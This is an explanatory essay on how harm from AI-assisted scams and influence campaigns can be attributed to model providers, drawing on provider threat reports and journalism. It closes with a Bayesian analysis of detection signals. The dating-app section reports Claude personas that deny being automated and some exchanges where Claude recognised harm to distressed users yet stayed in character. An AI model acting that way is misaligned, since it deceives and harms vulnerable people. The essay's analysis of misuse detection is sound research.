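# Attributing harm to AI model providers when crime is divided among many suppliers

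## How is an online scam divided into separate jobs?

Online scams and covert influence campaigns usually involve several people and companies. One person writes the messages, another supplies accounts or photographs, a company carries the advertisements, and a bank or money launderer moves the proceeds. AI models now do part of this work, mostly writing, translation and chat. A company that serves such a model to customers, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude), is a model provider. A supplier is anyone who sells a component of the campaign, lawfully or not, so the model provider is one supplier among several. The campaign organiser is the person or group that puts the components together and collects the money or gains the influence. When a campaign hurts people, it is hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to the model provider, and whether the provider should be held responsible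 for it.

### Operation "Date Bait"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives one of the fullest public accounts of a scam that used AI, a fraud against Indonesian men that the company's investigators named "Date Bait". It very likely ran from Cambodia. It combined two older frauds: the romance scam, in which the target pays for the affection of someone who does not exist, and the task scam, in which he pays to unlock earnings or prizes that never arrive.

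A target first saw a paid social media advertisement for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service. The scammers had chosen advertising keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to reach men with a taste for luxury. The link opened a chat with an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of types of women and relationships. The chatbot then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code, much as a legitimate sales team would.

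On Telegram the receptionist's conversation grew more romantic and more sexually explicit, and led to an invitation to join a dating platform, "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a feed congratulating fictitious clients on their bonuses and prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor", who was a human member of staff, took over and pressed him to complete a series of "missions", each costing more than the last, such as buying a "VIP card", paying to support a "chosen girl" in a competition, or putting down a hotel deposit.

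The scammers called the final payment the "kill". They invented one more fee, such as a "verification deposit", to collect a larger sum. One letter demanded Rp 20,500,000 to correct a fictitious data error in the LoveCode system and promised a bonus in return. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, apparently by mistake, since it was worth closer to $1,200 at the time. When a victim had sent as much as he could, the scammers blocked him on Telegram and marked the case closed.

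The scam operation was organized much like an ordinary sales office. Its managers tracked performance across departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Status reports listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value. The supervisors spoke Chinese and the workers Indonesian, so even internal messages needed translation.

This office used OpenAI's models in two ways. Staff used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, and one customer also used the application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to the model and receive replies without anyone typing into a chat window. Several essential jobs involved neither the accounts nor the API.

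| Job | What performed it |
|---|---|
| Writing the advertisements, making the logo and a picture of a receptionist | ChatGPT |
| Putting the advertisements in front of chosen users | The social media platform's advertising system |
| The receptionist's first chat | An AI chatbot, presumably through the API |
| The receptionist's conversation on Telegram | Staff with ChatGPT, alongside automation through the API |
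| The mentor's messages | Staff with ChatGPT, for writing and translating |
| Carrying the later conversation | Telegram |
| Moving the victim's money | Bank transfers and digital wallets |
| Daily reports, internal translation, analysis of accounts, help with the website and the API | ChatGPT |

Some jobs in the table mattered more to the scam than others, but the table doesn't show how much each one mattered. ChatGPT or the API appears in most rows, which doesn't establish that the model was central. OpenAI judged that the targeted advertisements, which depended on another company's system, were a key driver of engagement. The scammers also calculated the "kill" values themselves, even where ChatGPT wrote the report that contained them.

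The size of the harm is uncertain too. OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from messages the scammers typed or pasted into its products. These suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Some of those targets may not have lost money, and staff who report to a supervisor have some reason to exaggerate their results. OpenAI's estimate that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month calls for the same caution. Banks and wallet companies hold the records that could settle the matter. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) also relies on users' own conversations for evidence that individuals lost thousands of dollars to a later Cambodian network.

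### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) divides online scams into three stages: the "ping" is first contact, the "zing" is generating enthusiasm, and the "sting" is taking the victim's money. By 2026, OpenAI's investigators had widened the zing to emotional pressure of any kind, including romantic attachment and alarm over an unpaid bill or a supposed legal risk.

In Date Bait, the advertisement and the first chat were the ping, the long conversation on Telegram was the zing, and the "kill" was the sting. These stages can overlap. OpenAI counts the mentor's missions as part of the zing, although the victim was already paying for them, and in other scams a single text message with an implausible offer is both the ping and the zing.

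The scheme is good for recognising a scam from the target's side, but it is less useful for dividing up responsibility because its stages do not correspond to separate jobs. One ChatGPT account could serve all three stages, while the advertising platform served only the first. The scheme also leaves out back-office work, which a large scam needs even though it involves no contact with victims. In the network that OpenAI described in July 2026, for example, users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and wrote advertisements for "chatter" jobs.

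### One organisation or many sellers

As far as the published evidence shows, Date Bait did most of its work in-house. Its departments passed the target from one to the next, and supervisors tracked him throughout.

Interviews with insiders suggest that scam compounds in Southeast Asia commonly divide the work into separate jobs. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, from trafficked workers to money launderers, about romance scams that end in fake cryptocurrency investments. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with targets and built up their trust. The other 13% were upper management, who handled strategy and technical infrastructure as well as extracting and laundering the money. Low-level workers had to hand over each target whose trust they had won, because the managers reserved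 the job of extracting money for their most skilled people.

The percentages come from a single division, which the researchers reconstructed from insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims drew, and figures that personnel staff confirmed. They should not be applied to the whole industry, though Gressel and colleagues sometimes do this. The evidence for the handover to senior staff is stronger, since it came up across all the interviews.

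Every part of an organisation like this is criminal, and somebody in it knows the whole plan. That helps an investigator, because a provider that comes across a supervisor's account may find the victims, the staff and the expected takings in one document, as OpenAI did with the Date Bait status reports.

Attribution gets harder when the organiser buys components from independent sellers. Even the compounds buy some components this way. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that, according to a team leader, a copy of an investment website, including its source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Workers also set up dating and social media profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages that draws on Reddit data, outlines a wider scam economy with separate roles for message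 writers, infrastructure suppliers and money launderers.

It is difficult to measure how far these sellers are separate people. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied 50,761 user accounts in nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network. It sorted the communities into six stages, from hacking tools and stolen data through forged identities to laundering, and found that 71.6% of the accounts were active in only one stage. This figure probably overstates specialisation, because many accounts posted briefly and never returned, and an account that posts only once cannot appear in two stages.

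In a second, more persuasive test, Sundriyal and colleagues compared the forum with randomised networks that keep the number of connections at each point, so that differences in activity alone cannot produce the result. The communities for forged identities, attacks on banks and money laundering still shared few members, while those for hacking, stolen data and fraud techniques overlapped heavily. Members therefore do specialise, mostly towards the end of the process. However, Dread hosts discussion rather than transactions, so membership is only a rough guide to who sells what.

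AI output can be one of the goods on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a 2025 case in which someone set up a Telegram bot that generated dating-app messages as a service for other scammers. The AI provider's customer is the bot's seller, the seller's customers are the scammers, and the victims are a step further away. The provider's records may contain no fake dating site's name, payment demand or list of victims, only requests for friendly messages. These requests are close to the "gray zone" described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which covers translations, code changes and websites that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The same bot may also serve many campaigns at once, so an investigator with a complete record of its output still could not tell which message was used in which fraud.

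### Access to the model

Some intermediaries, called resellers, hold accounts with a model provider and sell access to others, with or without the provider's permission. A network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps, which Anthropic disrupted in 2026, bought access from such resellers and used several companies' AI models for separate roles. A reseller's account can mix the traffic of many unrelated people, and the provider can learn little about any of them from the name on the account.

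The provider of an open-weight model has even less oversight of how it is used. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds, so a campaign organiser can run a copy on private machines. The developer then has no account to close or chat history to read. An influence operation linked to Chinese law enforcement, which OpenAI described alongside Date Bait, appears to have used locally deployed models. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, the operators seem to have gone ahead without it.

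When access runs through a provider, the main written rules are in its usage policy, which every customer accepts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also require prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. This requirement covers resellers but not every app that uses a model. Date Bait broke OpenAI's rules on fraud from its first advertisement. Such a breach gives the provider grounds to ban an account. Whether the provider could have noticed the breach earlier depends on what the account contained.

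### What "attribution" means

In a case like this one, "attribution" can mean identifying who committed the crime, estimating how much of the harm each contribution caused, or deciding who should answer for that harm. Attributing harm to a model provider concerns the last two, and the culprits' identity matters mainly as background.

In security work, "attribution" nonetheless usually means identifying who is behind an operation. Anthropic, for example, uses the word for the evidence that ties a hacking campaign to a particular group, in that case one linked to the Russian state. OpenAI makes the same kind of attribution when it judges that Date Bait very likely came from Cambodia. Identifying everyone who worked on the scam there would not establish whether ChatGPT made it any worse.

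Measuring how much harm AI caused requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Anthropic calls the additional harm an actor caused with AI "uplift", and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. For Date Bait, nobody has observed how many men would have paid if the mentors had worked with a hired translator or ordinary translation software. OpenAI says that in general a scam's method of distribution plays a significant role in its success however much AI the scammers use, but adds that the evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between scams.

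Responsibility depends not only on causation but also on factors such as what a person knew and what choice they had. Of the 145 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, 115 were low-level scammers in the compounds, most of them survivors of trafficking, who worked to quotas under threat of violence. The fraud depended on their typing, yet hardly anyone would hold them as responsible as the managers who forced them to do it. A model provider could be in nearly the opposite position, with a modest causal share but the freedom and means to investigate a suspicious account. OpenAI tells its customers that "we hold people accountable for inappropriate use of our services". That statement covers the company's relationship with its users, but not what it might owe to a man in Indonesia who never used ChatGPT himself.

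## What do the specialised suppliers sell, and to whom?

Online scammers mostly buy things that honest businesses also buy. Advertising agencies hire models, exporters pay for translation, and website owners rent server space. A few markets, such as the trade in stolen payment cards, have no honest customers. Most others have both honest and criminal customers, and how easily sellers can tell them apart varies widely by market.

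### Image libraries

A scammer posing as a lover needs many pictures of the same person, because a target who chats for months will ask for more. Such a set of photographs or videos is called an image library. The scammer can steal the pictures, generate them with AI or pay somebody to pose.

Stolen pictures cost nothing, and the person in them is a victim rather than a supplier. But a reverse image search may lead the target to that person, and the scammer can't produce a new photograph when the target asks for proof. Generated pictures have no real person behind them to find, and a person hired as a model can send a new picture on request.

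In July 2026 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation of hired models on a group of dating sites that includes AmoLatina and Dating.com. The Social Discovery Group (SDG), based in Malta, owns the sites, which charge customers for almost every interaction. On AmoLatina a credit cost between 40 and 80 cents, depending on how many the customer bought at once. A minute of chat took one credit, an email ten and a video fifteen, so opening a video cost between $6 and $12. Maria, a divorced mother in Cyprus, spent $61,141 on conversations with three profiles, but the people behind them never agreed to a live call. She later identified the men in the pictures as Brazilian models.

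The people in the photos may earn very little. A Colombian model, who asked ICIJ not to name her, said a photographer who recruited for dating platforms paid her 300,000 pesos, about $83, for her first profile photos. A customer would spend that much opening seven to fourteen videos at AmoLatina's prices. The recruiter recorded her identity document and had her sign a contract. Other people wrote the messages. She said that when a man wanted proof that a woman was real, the recruiters would ask the model for a photo on the spot.

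Some firms reportedly hold such pictures in bulk. ICIJ cites the Russian news outlet Verstka, which spoke to staff of Web Flex, a company in Tbilisi that runs chats on Dating.com and a sister site. They described a database of about 2,000 models' profiles, from which a chat operator, the worker who writes messages in the model's name, could choose up to 300 at a time. Verstka also reported that the operation used AI extensively to generate photos, videos and voice messages, so hired and generated images may well appear in the same conversation.

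SDG denies most of this. It told ICIJ that it does not pay models or non-paying users, does not employ chat operators directly or indirectly, and forbids profiles run by anyone other than the person pictured. It acknowledges hiring outside marketing partners, who recruit the non-paying users and provide them with translation, but says these partners may not pay users or write on their behalf. Dating.com denies working with companies like Web Flex, and SDG says it has hired an outside firm to investigate and has suspended payments to its affiliate partner. An American customer has sued one of the group's service providers under civil racketeering law, alleging that its sites are full of fake profiles that use paid models' photographs. The case went to arbitration and is still pending.

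ICIJ has strong evidence of what happened to the customers, several of whom kept their chat logs and payment records. Its evidence of what SDG knew is weaker and relies on an anonymous model, Verstka's sources, and a former contractor who says he earned $400 a month supervising chat operators. SDG accuses the contractor of demanding inflated payments. However, SDG's statement about a second Colombian model, whose pictures an American woman had fallen in love with, is awkward for the company. SDG said the model had passed its identity verification, but she told ICIJ that she was not the person using the site. If both statements are true, the check confirmed whose face was in the photographs but not who was typing.

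Sellers of image libraries differ in how much they can know about what the images are for. The model who received $83 understood the purpose well enough, since she described the recruiters as people who "do the talking and deceive men", and she soon quit. A model whose photographer mentioned only a dating site might understand much less. The recruiter who asks for a proof photograph in the middle of a conversation almost certainly knows the purpose. An AI company that generates a portrait can know the least, because game designers and advertisers ask for portraits too.

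### Accounts and engagement

Scammers then need accounts on which to post the pictures, and platforms usually require a working phone number for each account. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study of scam software for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, describes two services that supply such numbers. Tiger SMS sells virtual numbers for registering accounts. SMSBower is a marketplace where people can also rent out numbers and earn money from their own SIM cards. The study does not give either service's prices, but the $70 to $100 that compound workers paid for a ready-made identity gives some idea of what a finished profile is worth.

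Legitimate buyers of temporary phone numbers include software testers and people who want to keep their own number private. The seller never sees what an account opened with the number is used for, but it can see how many numbers each customer buys. Someone who buys hundreds is unlikely to want them for privacy.

Engagement farms sell the appearance of public interest. They supply accounts, followers, likes or comments that imitate those of real people. Some customers only want to look popular, while others want to influence political opinion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran entire political campaigns for its clients.

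The operator of this business controlled more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook and gave each a persona with its own political leaning. Claude, Anthropic's model, managed the personas. It decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post, and it wrote the comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image-generation tools and assessed the resulting images. Each client had a separate set of narratives.

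Anthropic concluded that this was probably a commercial service, because the accounts served clients with different political aims in several countries. The narratives resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but the company could not confirm that any state was involved. It named no clients and gave no prices. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the content went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred posting moderate opinions steadily to causing a sensation. Engagement is a weak measure of harm here, because it counts the people the bots reached, whether or not anybody changed their mind.

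An ordinary communications agency also writes in several voices for several clients, and might well use Claude to draft the replies. This business was deceptive because its accounts posed as unconnected citizens. The operator obviously knew that, and the clients presumably did too, since it was what they were paying for. As with the dating-message bot, Anthropic's only customer was the seller of the service.

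### Hosting and internet access

Internet companies are even further from the victim. The best evidence about them is *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press with the American documentary series FRONTLINE. It draws on tens of thousands of leaked scam-centre files and interviews with 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers.

To find out which companies carry the compounds' traffic, reporters analysed 202,013 connections from devices at four compounds in Myanmar, all linked to organisations under US sanctions. The data came from the advertising industry, which collects and sells the locations and internet addresses of many phones. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organisation, obtained the records, and reporters matched each internet address to the company that held it. Companies registered in the United States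 carried one in five connections, more than companies from any other country outside the region. They included Cogent Communications, AT&T, DigitalOcean and Oracle.

That fraction describes the sample and is weak evidence of the share of scams that depend on American networks. The Associated Press explains in its *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026) that the data cover only devices that report their location and can't show what a connection was for. The company involved may have hosted a fake investment site, hidden a scammer's location or merely passed traffic along. Some of the phones could also have belonged to trafficked workers writing to their families.

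Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, is the largest internet provider in Myanmar. After a crackdown on the compounds in autumn 2025, it said it had cut off 2,500 Starlink kits near them. Satellite images show that at least 25 new compounds have appeared since then. Devices at at least 13 of these went online through Starlink between March and the end of May 2026.

The Associated Press found no evidence that any of these companies had broken the law. The network companies said they cannot see the content they carry, but that they act on valid abuse reports and cooperate with law enforcement. Oracle said it was working with the police on the material it had received. UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company with servers in the United States, said the questions had led it to refine its risk assessments. Starlink did not respond to detailed questions. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications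 professor at Penn State University, said the abuse can be identified and at least partly fixed, but companies have no reason to spend money on it while "the cost of facilitating scamming is zero".

The companies' defence is sound for the content of messages, but weaker for facts they can learn without reading messages, such as where a satellite dish is. A provider can learn much more about a customer from a dish inside a walled compound that appeared after the crackdown than a company relaying encrypted data between continents can learn from the data. Hosts can also learn about their customers from complaints. Most hosts at least claim to act on complaints, but so-called bulletproof hosts attract customers by ignoring them. A bulletproof host may not know which crime a customer has in mind, but it has a fair idea that the customer chose it because it ignores complaints.

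### Software built on AI models

A compound could subscribe to ChatGPT directly, as the Date Bait office did, but many seem to prefer software that others have built around such models. Di Girolamo worked with the Associated Press to examine two product lines that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used: KT Smart Translation and a suite of 13 tools from a seller called 007TG. He downloaded some of the programs to see which AI models they called, and traced the sellers through company registers, website registrations and old advertisements.

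Each of the main tools has an obvious respectable use.

| Tool | What it does | A lawful customer |
|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Translates chats on 14 platforms into over 100 languages, through Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Papago | An exporter with foreign buyers |
| KT's roleplay chatbot, built on GPT-4 | Remembers facts about a profession and suggests replies in character | A salesperson with a technical product |
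| 007TG's SCRM Champion, built partly on OpenAI's models | Puts accounts on 15 platforms into one inbox, drafts replies and tracks each contact | A customer service team |
| 007TG's CloudSeven, which can call over 20 models and AI services | Takes screenshots of workers' desktops and reports on their behaviour | An employer with remote staff |

The same functions serve different purposes in a scam compound. The inbox lets one worker run dozens of false identities, and the contact records let him pass a victim on to a colleague. SCRM Champion also tracks emotional shifts in a target's replies, which could help a shop notice an annoyed customer or a scam supervisor check whether a victim is falling in love. KT can translate chat logs into Chinese at any time, which helps managers who can't read what their workers are writing.

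Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, used software of this kind to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. He told the Associated Press that he often chatted with more than 100 people at once and had four days to make each one fall in love. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most can't have received much more than a greeting, and the records don't show how many paid.

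TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, found for the Associated Press that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that payment records connect 007TG to at least four scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. It is unknown how much of that they made because of the software. Their purchases show only that they thought the software was worth its price, which neither investigation gives.

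Di Girolamo thinks the sellers may have designed their products for scammers, based on several facts taken together. Both sellers traded mainly through Telegram. KT accepted payment in cryptocurrency, claimed to be a Singaporean company that does not appear in Singapore's register, and advertised on at least six near-identical websites, with testimonials from customers who were probably invented. Several of the 007TG tools offered ways to hide that one person was running many accounts. None of this proves intent. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026) acknowledges that the software has "legitimate and illegitimate uses". Both sellers described their products as help for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, but a firm selling only to such businesses would have little need to hide its owners.

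Di Girolamo concludes that 007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a marketing company in Singapore that signed a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud in 2024. Both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven appeared on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace. An AI company that checked this customer's background might well have found the agreement reassuring. In December 2025, 007TG announced that hackers had crippled its systems and that it was closing down.

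In brief responses to the Associated Press, OpenAI and Google said that they have robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing their tools. OpenAI banned three accounts after the reporters shared their information. The reporters found no sign that either company had acted illegally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared AI to a utility such as electricity or water. That comparison puts model providers in the same position as the network companies, which isn't quite right. Unlike a network, which can carry an encrypted message without reading it, a model has to process the text of a request to answer it. The provider of the model behind KT's translator could in principle see every sentence it translated, though individual sentences, such as "Did you sleep well?", might look innocent.

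Other sellers are far less discreet. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot, very probably the dating-message service mentioned earlier, whose seller marketed it for romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered several companies' models, advertising Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies and other models for improving profile pictures. It covered targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, although its own messages were mostly in Chinese. The number of people deceived could be much larger than the number of users, or smaller if many users were only curious.

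The same report covers two businesses whose own products were criminal. A Spanish speaker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to maintain an invitation-only shop that checked and resold stolen payment cards. Somebody else used Claude to build parts of a service selling synthetic identities, which belong to no real person. Both sellers knew what their customers wanted. Anthropic supplied programming help, and much of the code behind a shop for stolen cards would work equally well in a legal online shop.

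### Payment and escrow

These sellers and the scammers all have to collect money from strangers, and cryptocurrency is popular with both. Burns Koven (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee for the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, said scammers choose it, as legitimate users do, because payments are instant and cross borders. She added that it ought to put criminals at a disadvantage, because investigators can trace many of these assets and have them frozen.

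KT's customers could pay through Tron, a cryptocurrency network that, according to Di Girolamo, carried more than half of the world's illegal cryptocurrency activity in 2024. This doesn't mean that most payments on Tron are criminal, and accepting Tron reveals little about a seller.

Banks know more about what their customers do, partly because they have to ask. ICIJ reviewed a leaked report that the Bank of New York Mellon sent to the US Treasury about 197 wire payments in 2013 and 2014, worth $861,121.92 in total. They came from a "shell-like" company that handled translation and gifts for AnastasiaDate, one of the sites now in the SDG group. The bank noted that the payment descriptions were vague. In such a report, a bank warns the authorities that something seems wrong but accuses nobody of a crime. SDG said that AnastasiaDate knew of no investigation.

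Criminals cannot sue a seller who takes their money and disappears, so guarantee markets hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. One such market was Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace with strong ties to the scam industry. Its public groups effectively stopped trading around December 2025, as 007TG was closing, but Di Girolamo found no confirmed link between the two. An escrow service can hardly claim not to know what is being sold, because settling a dispute over whether a batch of accounts was as described requires knowing that accounts were for sale.

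### Why specialisation pays

The simplest reason to buy from a specialist is to share the cost of development. If a program like SCRM Champion costs *F* to build and *c* to supply to each customer, a compound that builds its own pays *F* + *c*, while a seller with *n* customers can break even by charging each of them *F*/*n* + *c*. With made-up figures of $200,000 for *F* and $500 for *c*, the compound working alone pays $200,500, and each of 100 customers pays $2,500. Image libraries spread costs in much the same way, since one set of photographs can support many conversations at once. A woman in New York told ICIJ that two of her friends had heard from the same "Enzo" who was declaring his love to her.

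Selling to honest customers as well, such as exporters, makes the economics even more favourable, because the supplier can spread its costs over more buyers. A large model provider is the extreme case, since it recovers the enormous expense of training a model from many customers, nearly all of them legitimate. For the price of a subscription, scammers can use a model that no criminal group could have afforded to build. In that sense the lawful market subsidises the criminal one, as it also does with telephones.

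Specialisation also lowers the skill each person needs. Operators wrote the Colombian model's love letters, so no one needed both good looks and the ability to write them. KT's translator lets a compound recruit people who share no language with their targets, and its roleplay chatbot lets a worker with little schooling pose as a professional.

Another attraction is limited exposure. A photographer who sells a set of pictures never meets the victims or handles their money, and can tell the police very little about the people who do. The scammers benefit too, because the arrest of one supplier need not expose the others. But each extra seller might cheat the buyer or talk to the police. And when a supplier with many criminal customers shuts down, it disrupts all of them unless they can switch quickly. CloudSeven offered a long list of models, so if one AI company banned its users, they could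 easily choose another company's model from the menu.

AI may weaken some of these reasons for dividing the work. Anthropic describes an extortionist who used Claude Code to break into networks, sort the stolen data and write the ransom notes. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month. The company argues that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team. If so, an organiser who once hired a translator, a programmer and a copywriter could replace all three with one model, and its provider would supply a larger share of the work.

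The popularity of the romance bot and KT points the other way. Their customers could have used a general-purpose chatbot but chose a ready-made product. Nobody appears to have measured which tendency is stronger. The jobs most open to replacement are those that consist of text, code or pictures. A scammer who has automated all of those still needs other suppliers for phone numbers, an internet connection and somewhere to receive the money.

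## Why can each step look harmless to the company providing it?

A supplier often doesn't know the fact that makes a request harmful, such as what an advertisement promised the victim or who will use the goods. The dating-app network that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 is an unusually detailed example. Its organiser divided the work among several AI models, hired people, two app stores and outside payment processors.

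### A dating network with more bots than people

Anthropic calls the case GTG-15001, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for actors it has caught abusing AI. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps, with names such as DORA, KIRA and LOVIA, for users in the United States. It advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four profiles in a user's feed were personas run by Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

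That is about two messages a second, day and night. But a single persona accounts for only around 500 messages in the fortnight, or 36 a day, which a keen human dater could manage.

Messages and matches used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins to keep talking. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other parts of the system generated fake likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded "video" when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

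The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited by invitation as gig workers. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do. This helped convince users that the app was genuine. For each matched user, a weaker model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one to send it. That reply replaced any automatic reply Claude was preparing, so a user matched with a real person may still have been talking to Claude some of the time. The studio paid the workers for each message, call and follow-back.

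Nobody has published how much the users lost. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, notes that Anthropic also didn't disclose the users' ages and sexes, the studio's name, or whether any victim had gone to the police. *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, compares the case with FBI figures showing nearly $1 billion in losses to romance scams in one year. How much of that was lost through apps like these is unknown.

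### What each party saw

| Party | What it handled | An innocent explanation | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, as the personas | Romantic messages and instructions for each character | A roleplay or companion app | The promise that members were human, and the payments |
| The small reply-suggestion model | Short replies, attractiveness scores for faces, checks on photos and voice clips | Routine features of a dating app | The fact that most profiles had no person behind them |
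| The image editor | Pictures for avatars | Game design or advertising | Where the pictures would appear |
| The gig workers | Suggested replies, video calls, follow-backs | Paid hosting on a social app | Possibly, how many other profiles were automated |
| Apple's and Google's app stores | The apps as they behaved during review | Separate, unremarkable dating apps | The hidden features, the links between the apps and the outside payment route |
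| The payment processors | Purchases of coins | Sales of credit for a chat service | The conversations that led to the purchases |

The entries for the workers and the payment processors are partly inference, since Anthropic describes what they did but not what anyone told them.

The companies lacked information for different reasons. The image company had no need to know where a portrait would appear, and few companies of its kind would ask. The app stores review apps before selling them, but the studio deceived them. It disguised the apps during review, made them look unrelated to one another and hid the route to outside payment processors.

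Organisers can also hide what they are doing from the people who work for them. Anthropic's discussion of biological research gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. According to Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected to the United States in 1992, some scientists learned the real purpose only when their superiors promoted them into an inner circle. It is hard to tell whether the dating studio's gig workers were in a similar position. They must have known they were sending replies they had not written to people who thought otherwise, but they may not have known that three quarters of the profiles were bots.

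The first row of the table understates what Anthropic knew, because the studio used Claude to build the apps as well as for conversations. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote the code that invented likes or misled reviewers. But the studio spread its work across resellers, many throwaway organisations and its employees' accounts, so one account might have contained only code and another only chat. A later section discusses what a provider can learn by connecting such accounts.

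### Why the instructions read as ordinary roleplay

A business that builds an app on Claude gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation. Anthropic found that the studio's prompt read like one for an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and that no exchange showed the charging or the deception. Claude replied in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

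Romantic roleplay is a large and mostly lawful business. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026) reports that Talkie, a companion app whose chats are often romantic, had an estimated 11 million monthly users in October 2026. Talkie and its Chinese version brought in more than 60% of the 2024 income of their owner, the AI company MiniMax. The developer of such an app has good reason to tell a model to stay in character and to make excuses when a user asks for a video call that no one can provide. The users have chosen an AI companion, so the excuse is part of the fiction. A dating app that promises human members could use the same prompt, word for word, to deceive its users.

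Even so, Anthropic's description is a little generous. An instruction never to disclose automation goes further than an instruction to stay in character, because it also applies when a user sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a machine. That is a reason to find out how the app describes itself to the public, though it doesn't prove fraud. Anthropic may not have been able to find this out easily, since traffic that arrives through a reseller may not identify the app.

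In a small number of the sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, the intermediate text a model can write before it answers, but still replied in persona. These included conversations where users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Such cases are harder to explain by missing information. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges it sampled or how many were of this kind.

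A seriously ill person might need something other than a scripted romance, and recognising that requires no knowledge of coins or app-store listings. An honest companion app would owe such a user the same care. The division of work may explain why the fraud went unnoticed in a given exchange, but not why Claude stayed in character with someone in acute distress.

A product with an ordinary purpose can still be unsafe. Apple removed the app Talkie from its store worldwide in November 2026, after media reports alleged that the app's characters had sent sexualised messages to children. Talkie was rated 18+, but users could simply state their own age.

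### What a single warning sign is worth

Suppose a provider notices that an account is producing romantic messages for hundreds of characters. How worried should it be? That depends on how common criminals are among its customers and on how much more often they show this sign than honest customers do. The second quantity is called the likelihood ratio of the signal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

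posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the account is criminal before the provider sees the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. In an invented case, 1 account in 10,000 is criminal, and the signal is 20 times likelier to come from a criminal account than from an honest one. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 20 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 500, or a 0.2% probability that the account is criminal, so it is still almost certainly honest.

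If the provider sees three independent signals of this strength, the odds are multiplied by 20 three times, or by 8,000 in total. They become about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of them criminal, and each of three signals appears in 40% of criminal accounts and 2% of honest ones. Any one signal would flag 400 criminal accounts and about 200,000 honest ones. All three would appear together in 64 criminal accounts and 80 honest ones. A small team could investigate those 144 accounts by hand, but it would miss the other 936 criminal accounts.

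Now suppose that three companies serve the same criminal and each holds one of the signals. Each correctly estimates about a 0.2% chance that the customer is a criminal, and would have to ban about 500 honest customers for every criminal it caught. Their combined evidence would raise the estimate to 44%, but to combine it they would have to share it and work out that the three accounts belong to the same customer.

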